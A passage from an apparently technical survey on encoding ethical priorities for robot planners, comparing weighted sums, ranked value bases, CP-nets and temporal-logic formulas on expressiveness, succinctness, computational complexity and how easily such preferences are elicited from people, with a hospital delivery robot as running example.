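Suppose a robot should minimise its dangerous acts and consider the number of people it annoys only to break ties. If each dangerous act has a penalty of 100 and each annoyed person a penalty of 1, a plan with one dangerous act has a lower total penalty than a plan that annoys 101 people. Raising the penalty for a dangerous act to 1,000 only moves the threshold to 1,001 people. If no plan can annoy more than 50 people, a penalty of 51 for each dangerous act is enough, but without a limit, no fixed penalties can reproduce the ordering.

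A single number per plan can still do it, as long as the number isn't a weighted sum. Let d be the number of dangerous acts and n the number of annoyed people, and score each plan as follows:

score = −(d + n / (n + 1))

Annoying one person adds 1/2 to a plan's cost, a second person adds 1/6 and a third adds 1/12. The total stays below 1, the cost of a dangerous act, however many people the robot annoys. However, a planner that adds a fixed cost for each action can't use this formula directly, because the cost of annoying someone depends on how many people the robot has already annoyed.

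In classical planning, every complete ordering of plans has a score that matches it. With finitely many actions, one can list all the finite plans and score them in order, giving each plan the same number as an earlier plan it ties with, or otherwise one that places it correctly among the earlier plans. Such a number always exists because there is a real number between any two others.

### Risk, time and other continuous quantities

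This argument fails if plans can differ by arbitrarily small amounts in a measured quantity. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities.

If a robot's plans can have any level of safety x and any level of speed y between 0 and 1, and safety always comes first, then no function can represent the order of the plans with real numbers. Suppose that a function U did. For each level of safety x, the faster plan is better, so U(x, 1) is higher than U(x, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because even the slowest plan at a higher level of safety is better than the fastest plan at a lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But there are fewer, because one can list all the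 fractions but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

The result matters for ethical planning when actions have uncertain effects, because probabilities are continuous. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from the standard theory of choice under risk, in which a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of a single utility. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, representing preferences may need a list of utilities compared lexicographically.

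Shakerinava and colleagues show how a single safety requirement can violate continuity. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. The agent then needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their example, an agent pursues a high reward only when the direction leading to it is as safe as the other.

A weight can't replace the first number, as the hospital robot example shows. Suppose the robot also has a chime that clears the corridor immediately but has a probability p of startling a surgeon. If safety has a weight of 6 and promptness a weight of 1, asking is worth 6, and the chime is worth 6(1 − p) + 1 on average. The robot therefore uses the chime whenever p is below 1/6. If safety has a weight of 1,000, it uses the chime whenever p is below 1/1,000. Under a strict priority for safety, it uses the chime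 only if p is zero.

Skalse and Abate's main theorem generalises the point. Given several reward functions and a rule for combining them, a single reward function can order all of an agent's policies as the rule does only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. (A policy specifies what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness.) Apart from special cases, this requirement excludes lexicographic order. It also excludes maximising the worst of several rewards, counting how many rewards reach a threshold, and maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

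This doesn't contradict the construction of steep weights. In a classical plan, values are either true or false, so the smallest violation of a major value is a whole violation. When policies can mix probabilities, they can violate the major value to an arbitrarily small degree, which a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh in a sum.

Under a lexicographic order over probabilities, the robot would hardly ever consider anything ranked below safety, because two estimates of risk are rarely exactly equal. For a hospital, it seems more sensible to keep the risk below a threshold, such as one in a million, and then minimise delay. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward generally can't express this kind of rule, and a lexicographic order over the raw probabilities can't either. A value base could, if its formulas could refer to probabilities.

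### Preferences about combinations

Adding up weights on separate features assumes that each feature makes the same difference whatever else is true of the plan. This requires what decision theorists call preferential independence, which means that the preference for having a feature doesn't depend on the other features.

Equality between two children violates this condition. Suppose the designer gives a weight of a to Adam having a toy and b to Beth having one, and prefers that both or neither have a toy rather than only one. Giving toys to both is better than giving one only to Adam only if a + b is greater than a, so b must be positive. Giving a toy to neither is better than giving one only to Beth only if 0 is greater than b, so b must also be negative, and no weights can meet both requirements.

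Ranks have the same problem. If a value base contains only "Adam has a toy" and "Beth has a toy", a plan that satisfies one is always better than a plan that satisfies neither, however the designer ranks the two formulas. Grandi and colleagues' childcare robot can pursue equality because its value base includes a separate formula for equality. A designer who prefers weights can attach a weight to that formula and leave out the other two.

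The same technique works when the relative importance of two features depends on a third. Fixed weights on *prompt* and *courteous* can't make promptness count more in an emergency and courtesy count more otherwise. The PP preference for urgent deliveries got around this with the formula "not urgent, or prompt". With a weight of 8 for safety, 4 for that formula, 2 for courtesy and 1 for promptness, the totals in the corridor are:

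| Delivery | (ask, move) | (horn, move) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 |
| Not urgent | 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 |

The technique needs a language that can describe the combination, and Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't always do so. Their method handles features of individual objects, such as a candidate's gender, but not features of a whole selection, such as gender balance. In LTLf, any combination of formulas built with *and*, *or* and *not* is also a formula. At the extreme, a designer could write one formula for each combination of n features and weight or rank all 2ⁿ of them separately. Both approaches could then state any complete ordering of the combinations, but the list would be very long.

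### Plans that no weighting selects

Suppose the robot has three ways to get through a crowded corridor, and the hospital cares about both the delay and the number of people it annoys:

| Plan | Minutes late | People annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the horn | 0 | 10 |
| Ask everyone to move | 10 | 0 |
| Ring a small bell | 6 | 6 |

No other plan is at least as good as the bell on both counts, so the bell is undominated, but a weighted sum always selects the horn or asking instead, whatever the weights. Let each minute add a penalty of a and each annoyed person a penalty of b, both greater than zero. The total penalty is 10b for the horn, 10a for asking and 6a + 6b for the bell. If a is at least as large as b, the bell's penalty is at least 12b, which is more than the horn's. If b is larger, the bell's penalty is more than 12a, which is more than the penalty for asking.

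Ranks cannot select the bell, because putting delay first selects the horn and putting annoyance first selects asking. A rule that minimises the larger of the two numbers selects the bell, whose larger number is 6, compared with 10 for each of the others. The & operator in LPP works this way, since it uses the worse of two values.

The problem can't arise when all the features are separate true-or-false values. For any undominated plan, the designer can give a weight of 1 to each value it satisfies and a tiny weight to each of the others. A plan that satisfies a different set of values must miss at least one of those weighted 1, or it would dominate the first plan, and the tiny weights can't make up for the loss. Placing the values that the first plan satisfies at the top of a value base has the same effect. Grandi and colleagues note that, however one arranges the hospital robot's four formulas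 in levels, the best of its plans in the ordinary corridor are always (ask, move), (horn, move) or both.

With uncertain actions, the problem can appear even in a simple moral dilemma. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, after which a delivery arrives. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that exactly one of them dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each death has a utility of −10, so stealing has an expected utility of −5.

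Hal has three policies, if one counts theft as a separate consideration:

| Policy | Expected utility | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Steal now | −5 | 100% |
| Wait an hour, then steal if still alive | −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8 | 40% |
| Never steal | −6 + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4 | 0% |

All three policies are undominated, because each step down the table trades some utility for a lower chance of theft. Suppose theft has a penalty of t. Waiting an hour is better than stealing now only if t is greater than 5, and better than never stealing only if t is less than 1. No penalty meets both conditions. Under a weighted sum, Hal steals now if t is below 3.4 and never steals if t is higher. But a rule that limits the chance of theft to 50% and then maximises utility would select waiting an hour.

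A planner that finds candidate policies by repeating a single-objective search with different weightings will therefore miss some undominated policies, however many weightings it tries. Kolker and colleagues avoid this by keeping each consideration in a separate entry of a vector during the search. Their planner then chooses among policies by checking, for each possible outcome, whether another choice would foreseeably have been less likely to violate a moral theory.

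### Degrees, exchange rates and repetition

A weight can multiply a quantity, so with a penalty of 2 per minute, every extra minute of delay adds to the total penalty. A value base has to use thresholds. With the three values "never more than 5 minutes late", "never more than 10" and "never more than 15", the planner distinguishes four bands of delay, but it treats delays of 6 and 9 minutes the same.

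Ranked methods can represent how good or bad an option is on a criterion without using weights. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez et al., 2023) uses ordered labels, from strongly negative through neutral to strongly positive. In its example about diet, steamed vegetables are very healthy, a Caesar salad is healthy, sausages are unhealthy and chips are very unhealthy. To compare two options on equally important criteria, the method first subtracts each option's number of strongly negative labels from its number of strongly positive ones. It uses weaker labels only if the results are equal.

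If the robot used these labels, a plan that was very bad for courtesy and slightly good for ten equally important values would rank below a plan that was neutral on everything. The authors chose this rule so that labels of different strengths could not offset one another. Positive and negative labels offset each other only one for one, and only when they have the same strength.

Weights can express any exchange rate. If a hospital decides that a delay is as bad as annoying three people, the designer can set the penalties to 3 and 1. A value base can reproduce the resulting order if the numbers are limited, but only indirectly. In a corridor with five people, the total penalty runs from 0 to 8, so the designer would need eight formulas, one for "the penalty is 0", one for "at most 1", and so on up to "at most 7". The formula for "at most 3" would be true if the robot causes no delay and annoys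 at most three people, or causes a delay and annoys no one. If the hospital later decides that a delay is as bad as annoying four people, the designer has to rewrite the formulas.

Weights can also imply a trade-off that nobody intended. Kolker and colleagues give the example of assigning a utility of −10 to an injury and −100 to a death, which makes ten injuries as bad as one death. They consider this counterintuitive.

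If a plan can repeat actions without limit, a value base can't reproduce even a simple sum of penalties. Each of its N formulas is either true or false of a plan, so it can sort plans into at most 2ᴺ kinds, and plans of the same kind always tie. The hospital robot's four formulas allow at most 16 kinds. A penalty of 3 for every request to move gives totals of 3, 6, 9 and so on, so each additional request makes a plan worse. Any finite value base must treat some plans with different numbers of requests as equally good.

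## How short is the statement, and how hard is it to plan with?

With 20 binary features, writing one formula for every combination takes 1,048,576 formulas. In practice, statements have to be much shorter, and a planner has to be able to plan with them in reasonable time.

### Measuring length

One language is at least as succinct as another if it can express the other's statements with at most polynomial growth in length. Each translation must order all outcomes the same way as the original statement. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, point out that this ordering requirement is stricter than the one logicians use for inference, where a translation only has to preserve the best outcomes.

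The baseline is a table that lists everything. As Lang (2003) calculates in *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, a table of utilities needs one entry per outcome, and a table of pairwise comparisons needs roughly the square of that number. Suppose a plan can have n harmful features, and avoiding a graver one always takes priority over avoiding milder ones:

| Formalism | What the designer writes | Entries | With 20 features |
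|---|---|---|---|
| Table | a position for every combination | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| Weights | a number for every feature | n | 20 |
| Ranked list | the features in order | n | 20 |
| CP-net | "absent is better than present" for every feature | n | 20 |

The first three can express exactly this ordering. The CP-net is just as short but expresses much less, because it can't include the order of importance. It ranks one combination above another only if the second has all of the first's harmful features and at least one more. With 20 features, it ranks about 0.6% of all pairs. Conditions make a CP-net longer. A feature whose preferred value depends on three others needs eight lines, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

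### The length of priority weights

Weights that reproduce a strict order of importance have to double at every step, so the 20 weights run from 1 to 524,288. With 100 features, the largest is about 6 × 10²⁹. The values grow exponentially, but each doubling adds only one binary digit, so the 20 weights take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 binary digits in total, and n weights take n(n + 1)/2.

The same is true when a level contains several values. With ten levels of nine values each, the weights are 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a billion, and the 90 weights take 495 decimal digits in total. So weights can reproduce a value base under the quantitative comparison with only polynomial growth in length.

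Large weights can still cause trouble in software. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a planner that stores total costs this way can handle exactly 31 strictly ranked values. A 32nd could make the total overflow, and the planner might then assign a low cost to a terrible plan.

Translating weights into ranks is harder. One method puts all the values on a single level and repeats each one in proportion to its weight, with slightly different wording so that the copies count separately. Three versions of "never delayed" and one version of "never annoying" give a ratio of 3 to 1 under the quantitative comparison. This works for small weights, but a weight of a million, which takes only seven digits to write, needs a million copies. Coste-Marquis and colleagues left open whether a polynomial translation always exists.

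### Results on logical languages

Coste-Marquis and colleagues compare eight languages whose formulas describe a single outcome, without temporal operators:

- penalties for violated formulas
- penalties multiplied by how many facts would have to change to make the formula true
- three ways of using ranked formulas: counting the satisfied formulas level by level (leximin), comparing the sets of satisfied formulas level by level (discrimin), and looking only at the most important violated formula (best-out)
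- two conditional logics, with rules such as "ideally G if C"
- "all else being equal" statements, a more general form of the statements in a CP-net

Leximin and discrimin correspond to the quantitative and qualitative comparisons of a value base. The table shows whether a polynomial translation exists between four of the languages:

| From | To penalties | To leximin | To discrimin | To "all else being equal" |
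|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | – | open | not in CNF | no |
| Leximin | yes | – | not in CNF | no |
| Discrimin | no | no | – | no |
| "All else being equal" | no | no | not in CNF | – |

Some of the failures are due to limits in expressiveness, not length. For example, Discrimin can leave outcomes incomparable, so no set of penalties, however long, can reproduce it in general.

"Not in CNF" means that there is no polynomial translation if every formula must be a list of "or" clauses joined by "and". Suppose an ordering depends only on how many of 20 harms a plan avoids. Penalties and leximin need 20 short formulas. Discrimin compares sets, so it needs formulas such as "the plan avoids at least 10 of the 20". In CNF, this formula has one clause for each of the 167,960 possible groups of 11 harms, requiring the plan to avoid at least one harm in the group. Formulas that nest "and" and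 "or" freely can express the same condition in polynomial length, so the excess length comes more from the format than from the ranking.

Best-out is among the least succinct of the eight languages. With m formulas, it can sort outcomes into at most m + 1 grades, so it needs 1,048,575 formulas to strictly order all combinations of 20 features. None of the eight is the most succinct overall, because for each one, at least one other has no polynomial translation into it.

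The format matters for weights too. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006), in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, study languages that add up the weights of satisfied formulas and differ in which formulas they allow. One of their rules removes negation: a weight of 1 on "not a" becomes a constant 1 plus a weight of −1 on "a". Applied to "neither a nor b", the rule gives

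1 − [a] − [b] + [a and b]

where each bracket is 1 if its content is true and 0 otherwise. For "none of these ten harms occurs", the same expansion has 1,024 terms. No shorter list of conjunctions without negation will do, because every utility function has exactly one such representation. PDDL3 allows negation, so a designer can write the condition as one soft goal. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing utility functions via weighted goals*, compare a large number of these restricted languages on expressiveness, succinctness and the difficulty of finding the best outcome.

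### Can LPP state a value base briefly?

In 2023, Grandi and colleagues wrote that the language of Bienvenu and colleagues allows lexicographic combinations but can't efficiently model a value base. They made this claim in one sentence of their related work section, citing the 2006 version of the language.

The obvious translation does fail. A designer would want to apply *leximin* within each level and *lex* across the levels, but LPP doesn't allow one of these operators inside another. However, the definitions that Bienvenu and colleagues gave in 2011 allow a different translation, which uses *leximin* alone and gives each level its own value on the scale. For a robot with safety at level 1, and promptness and courtesy at level 2, it looks like this:

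```
leximin( safe[0],
         false[0] ≫ prompt[0.5],
         false[0] ≫ courteous[0.5] )
```

Here *false* is a formula that no plan satisfies, such as prompt ∧ ¬prompt. It is there only because LPP requires the first alternative in a list to have the best value. A satisfied value at level 2 therefore scores 0.5, and any violated value scores 1.

| Plan in the corridor | Safe | Prompt | Courteous | Sorted scores |
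|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ask, move) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| (horn, move) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| (ask, horn, move) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

*Leximin* first compares how many scores of 0 each plan has, which is the number of satisfied values at level 1. If those numbers are equal, it compares the number of scores of 0.5, and so on. This is the same as the quantitative comparison, and it takes one line per value. So the claim doesn't hold for that comparison, at least for the 2011 version of LPP.

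In the qualitative comparison, LPP can't state that two plans are incomparable, however long the statement is, because every LPP preference produces a complete order. Grandi and colleagues mention this as a separate difference between the two languages.

### The hidden cost of temporal formulas

A short preference can become much longer when a program prepares it for a planner. Soft goals about the final state add little to the planning problem. For 20 of them, Keyder and Geffner's translation adds only 41 actions, whatever the weights are.

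An ordinary planner tracks only the current state, so a common way to handle a formula about the whole history is to add an automaton, a simple machine that processes the history one step at a time and records what matters for the formula. For G¬annoyed, the automaton needs only two states, "nobody annoyed so far" and "someone annoyed". The planner updates the automaton after each action, and the soft goal becomes a condition on the automaton's final state.

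Nested formulas can need far more states. Suppose that whenever the robot asks someone to move, it must check on that person exactly ten steps later:

```
G(do(robot, ask) → X X X X X X X X X X do(robot, check))
```

To track when checks are due, the automaton has to record whether the robot asked at each of the last ten steps. That takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the delay is 20 steps, the formula is only ten symbols longer, but the automaton needs over a million states.

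A translation can represent all 1,024 states without writing them out, using ten true-or-false facts, one for each recent step, but the planner may still have to search through many of the combinations. Separate formulas have a similar effect. Ten values of the form "apologise to this person at some point" need only two automaton states each, but together they allow 1,024 combinations of apologies made and still owed.

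PPlan uses progression instead of automata, rewriting the formula after every action. The formula can also grow exponentially this way. To progress "φ until ψ", PPlan keeps a copy of the original formula and adds the progressed versions of φ and ψ, which may contain further copies if they have temporal operators. Bienvenu and colleagues report that simplifying the formulas greatly reduces their size in practice.

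This extra work comes from the temporal formulas, not from ranking them. It also arises when a designer attaches weights to the same formulas, but not when a designer ranks facts in the final state.

### Comparing two plans and finding the best one

Comparing two given plans under a value base is easy. Grandi and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. A program simulates both plans to get their histories, checks every formula on each history, starting with the formula's smallest parts, and then compares the results level by level. Checking a formula with 10 parts on a history of 101 states requires filling in about a thousand true-or-false entries.

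Finding out whether any better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a robot faces a moral conflict is also PSPACE-complete, so even finding out that no plan satisfies all the values can take a very long time.

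Ordinary planning has the same complexity. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. With 50 facts, it could have more than 10¹⁵ steps, too many to store. A program can find out whether a plan exists by guessing a state halfway along and checking the two halves separately, splitting each half in the same way. After 50 rounds of splitting, only single steps are left, and the program stores at most about 50 halfway points at once.

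Bienvenu and colleagues explain why temporal preferences don't put the problem in a higher complexity class. A plan may have to visit the same state twice, for example because the robot returns to apologise. But a program can label each state with the formulas still to be satisfied and search this larger set of states in the same way. Finding an optimal plan under an LPP preference is therefore also PSPACE-complete. They also cite a result by van den Briel and others that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a plan can reach a given quality in partial satisfaction planning, where goals may go unmet. So in the worst case, replacing ranks with numbers doesn't put the problem in an easier class.

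Limiting the length of the plan helps. If the limit is polynomial in the size of the problem, deciding whether some plan satisfies a temporal formula is NP-complete. Such problems are still hard in general, but a program can check a proposed plan quickly. This result seems more relevant to a hospital robot, whose useful plans probably have dozens of steps rather than trillions.

Lang's complexity results are about choosing an outcome from all those that satisfy a given formula, not about planning. Comparing two outcomes takes polynomial time under penalties, leximin and discrimin, but is PSPACE-complete under "all else being equal" statements, because the chain of single changes connecting two outcomes can be exponentially long. Checking that nothing beats a given outcome is co-NP-complete in all four languages. (A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof, in this case a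 better outcome.) Under "all else being equal" statements, confirming that nothing beats an outcome is therefore easier than comparing it with one particular alternative, which is unusual.

Lang also considers the problem of deciding whether some best outcome has a given property, such as deceiving a patient. Under penalties or leximin, a program can solve this with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. It can find the best achievable score, which all the best outcomes share, and then check whether an outcome with that score involves deception. Under discrimin, many best outcomes may satisfy different values, and the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder. Allowing incomparable plans can therefore make it harder to audit what a robot might do.

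Even comparing two plans is hard when other agents are involved. Grandi and colleagues prove that if a robot doesn't know what the people around it will do, comparing two plans by their best or worst cases is PSPACE-complete. They prove the same for deciding whether the robot would be to blame for violating a value.

### Judging a finished plan

Lindner and colleagues study a different task. Their program receives a finished plan and decides whether an ethical principle permits it.

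| Principle | It permits a plan if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions could not have prevented any harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, has a good goal and does more good than bad | co-NP-complete |
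| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher total utility | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan avoids any harm in its final state | PSPACE-complete |

The difficulty depends on how many alternatives the principle requires the program to consider. For deontology, the program reads through the plan once. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to consider every set of actions the agent could have left out, and a plan with 30 actions has over a billion such sets. For utilitarianism, the program can easily add up the utilities in the plan's final state, but it must also compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which is as hard as planning. Asimov's law requires the same comparison.

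These are all worst-case results, and a planner may do much better on ordinary problems. Neither Lindner and colleagues nor Grandi and colleagues report run times. The nearest measurements come from planning without ethics, such as Keyder and Geffner's test on competition problems. That test covered only soft goals about the final state, so it is weak evidence of how fast a planner would run with a value base full of nested temporal formulas.

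## Which is easier to obtain from people?

If a hospital wants its nurses to decide how the robot should behave, what it has to ask them depends on the formalism:

| To obtain | Someone has to ask |
|---|---|
| weights | How many annoyed visitors are as bad as one late delivery? |
| ranks | Which matters more, being on time or not annoying visitors? |
| conditional statements | Near the theatre, and all else being equal, is it better to ask or to sound the horn? |
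| temporal formulas | Does G(annoyed → F apologised) express what you mean? |

Nobody seems to have asked the same people all four kinds of question, so the evidence comes from separate studies that are hard to compare.

### Importance is not yet a weight

Most people will readily say how important something is, but a numeric weight also depends on how much of that thing is at stake.

Suppose a planner scores delay from 0 (none) to 1 (the longest possible) and multiplies the score by a weight of 3, while annoying someone adds a penalty of 2. If the longest possible delay is 5 minutes, each minute adds a penalty of 0.6, and annoying someone is as bad as a delay of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot then moves to a larger hospital, where delays can reach 30 minutes. With the same weights, each minute adds only 0.1, and annoying someone is as bad as a delay of 20 minutes. The nurses would have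 to raise the weight for delay from 3 to 18 to keep the original trade-off, although their opinion about delays hasn't changed.

A second problem arises when a designer splits one consideration into several. Suppose the designer replaces "annoying people" with "annoying patients", "annoying visitors" and "annoying staff". The three weights should add up to the old weight of 2, but each item looks serious when listed separately. If the nurses give each one 1.5, a horn blast that annoys all three groups carries a penalty of 4.5 instead of 2. The penalty for a delay is 3, so the robot now asks instead of sounding the horn.

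In experiments published in 1988 and 1993, the decision researcher Martin Weber and several colleagues found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of outcomes changed, and that they gave a consideration more total weight when it was split into parts.

A designer can reduce the first problem by asking about definite amounts, such as one minute of delay. The hospital robot's model doesn't allow this, because *delayed* is only true or false. A nurse assigning it a weight must guess whether it means thirty seconds or half an hour, so two nurses may give different weights only because they guessed differently.

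Ranks have this problem too. The answer to "Which matters more, safety or punctuality?" depends on how much of each is at stake, and someone who answers "safety" may be thinking of a serious accident rather than of slightly startling a surgeon. Splitting a value into several distorts ranks less, at least under the qualitative comparison of a value base, because that comparison doesn't count values.

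### Asking which plan is better

A designer can describe two plans and ask which is better, instead of asking about importance. Suppose the nurses would rather annoy two visitors than be late, but would rather be late than annoy four. If the planner adds up weights, a delay must weigh between two and four times as much as an annoyed visitor. Asking about three visitors would narrow the range.

Obtaining weights takes a manageable number of questions. If the designer knows that an exchange rate lies between 0 and 16, four questions locate it to within one, because each answer halves the range. Relating 20 features to one another takes 19 exchange rates, or 76 questions. Putting 20 features in a strict order takes at least 62 questions in the worst case, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those remaining. Since the two methods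 take a similar number of questions, if ranks are easier to obtain than weights, the reason must mainly be that each question is easier to answer or that people answer more consistently.

A single comparison can't show whether a nurse who can't choose between two plans considers them equally good or incomparable. To find out, a designer has to ask again with a slightly improved version of one plan. Comparisons also can't establish that one value has absolute priority. If someone would rather annoy 10, 100 or 1,000 people than do one dangerous thing, they may hold that safety always comes first, or they may just give it a weight above 1,000. Asking them directly whether safety always comes first is quicker, though they may not have considered the question.

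Researchers can also put such questions to a language model. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes a prompt for choosing which of two robot rules is more important to follow, based on how humans would expect a robot to behave. Another prompt is for finding ethical problems in a rule and proposing an amendment. A model can answer thousands of these questions in the time a nurse needs to answer one. But its answers are predictions of what people would say, so researchers still have to compare a sample of them with people's actual answers.

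### How people misread temporal logic

The best evidence about formulas comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL). The project started when two of the researchers attended a talk on using LTL in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed.

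In the first of four rounds, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. Greenman and colleagues picked the questions that revealed the most misunderstandings and used them in the later rounds. Some of these questions involved translating an English sentence into a formula, and others involved the reverse.

| Round | Participants | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when reading a formula |
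|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

The students in the second round had attended four lectures on LTL and completed a lab session and two assignments. All the researchers had encountered LTL before, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to verify software. People with less training, such as a nurse who had spent an afternoon learning it, would presumably do worse. But the questions were chosen because people got them wrong, so the error rates for ordinary sentences are probably lower.

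The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, G. In every round, at least one answer to each writing question omitted it. For the hospital robot, this mistake would turn G¬annoyed into ¬annoyed, which concerns only the first state.

Another common mistake concerned *until*. Half of the students in the second round and 9 of the 11 in the fourth seemed to believe that "φ until ψ" doesn't require ψ to happen. A nurse who shares this belief might approve ¬do(robot, horn) U do(robot, ask) as a ban on sounding the horn before asking. If the value ranks above punctuality, the planner will then make the robot stop and ask even when the corridor is empty.

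Greenman and colleagues used infinite histories, in which the last state repeats forever. Value bases use finite histories, which add at least one more source of mistakes because X¬open and ¬X open differ in the final state.

People made fewer errors in reading formulas than in writing them, so it might help to have a program write the formulas and people only check them. But a nurse who misreads *until* will confidently approve the wrong formula. A safer check may be to show people particular histories. In a third kind of question, Greenman and colleagues asked whether a short history satisfied a given formula. In the second round, they found a misconception behind 64 of 513 answers, or about one in eight. Nurses could judge whether the robot behaved properly in a history without seeing the formula, and a program could check whether their judgments match it.

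### Judging cases: when may someone cut in line?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected judgements of this kind about an everyday rule, "no cutting in line". They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. There were 25 scenarios in all, such as these:

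- A customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another one.
- A customer who is eating lunch wants to buy another soda.
- A traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.
- A traveller's flight leaves in three hours.

For each scenario, participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also made seven estimates, including how much it would help or harm the first person in line, the last person and the person cutting in, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Each person in the deli group answered these eight questions for 12 scenarios, or 96 questions in total.

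Acceptance varied by degrees from scenario to scenario, so the answers didn't follow a simple rule. Suppose the rule were that people may cut in if they don't want the main service, which would let the man with the spoon go ahead but not the woman who wants a sandwich. If everyone had followed it, they would have agreed almost unanimously about each scenario. Of the seven estimates, the one about what would happen if everyone did the same was most closely associated with whether people found cutting in acceptable. This estimate is hard for a planner to use, because what would happen if everyone acted this way isn't a property of any one plan's history.

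Half of the participants made their estimates before giving verdicts, and half afterwards. Awad and colleagues found no significant effect of order in any of the 25 scenarios. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to ask people for reasons as well as verdicts, since the extra questions don't seem to change the answers much.

To predict the verdicts, they extended CP-nets, the networks of "all else being equal" statements. An ordinary CP-net contains only variables that someone has preferences about. Their extension, the SEP-net, adds variables for the scenario, such as the place and the reason for cutting in, and for people's estimates. In the simpler of two versions, the program divides the values of each estimate into four ranges and records the most common verdict in each range. It then combines these records into a single prediction.

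In a 2025 summary with the same title, Awad and colleagues compared the two versions with standard machine-learning methods:

| Method | Correct predictions | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% | 182 s |
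| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6.2 s |

The model's better version only ties with XGBoost in accuracy, despite the claim in the summary's abstract that the model outperforms standard methods. It leads the random forest by about two percentage points, which is less than the variation between test runs, and clearly beats the other two methods. The published error rates imply that a program that always gave the more common verdict would have been right about 58% of the time.

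A designer who wants to obtain ethical preferences, such as a hospital engineer, would probably find this less helpful than the accuracy suggests.

The program predicts a person's verdict partly from their own estimates about the same case. A robot in a corridor doesn't have those estimates, so someone would have to supply them or write another program to predict them. The tables also cover only the 25 reasons in the survey. Adding another would require new data, although people can judge a new reason immediately.

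The study is also weak evidence for preference languages. The SEP-net expresses a preference between only two options, allowing someone to cut in and not allowing it. Most of the modelling goes into the estimates, which are numbers. Awad and colleagues also stress that the study describes what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

### Rules drafted by a language model

Zhong and colleagues start from principles instead of cases. In *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), a language model receives a planning problem and a principle such as privacy or beneficence (doing good), and drafts ethical rules for that problem. Their program then turns the rules into action costs for an ordinary planner. Across nine scenarios in three domains, they report that the rules had an average similarity of 0.82 to reference rules and that the model produced working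 code in 82.2% of cases, with minimal manual edits.

The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. It doesn't measure ethical correctness. "The robot may enter the room if the patient is asleep" and "the robot may not enter the room if the patient is asleep" differ by one word and could get a high score, although one permits what the other forbids. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had reproduced the reference rules, which may themselves be wrong or incomplete. A low score could mean that the model's output included something the writers of the reference rules had missed.

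The figure for code also doesn't measure whether the rules are good, because a program can run perfectly and still attach "dishonesty" to the wrong action. To find that out, someone would have to show the resulting plans to people who know the setting and ask whether the plans are acceptable.

Both figures come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a fairly small model from early 2025. Newer models would probably write working code more often, but that wouldn't resolve the question of ethical correctness.

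*Principles2Plan*, the prototype that Zhong and colleagues presented in December 2025, puts an interface on this pipeline. Zhong and colleagues lead the user through four pages:

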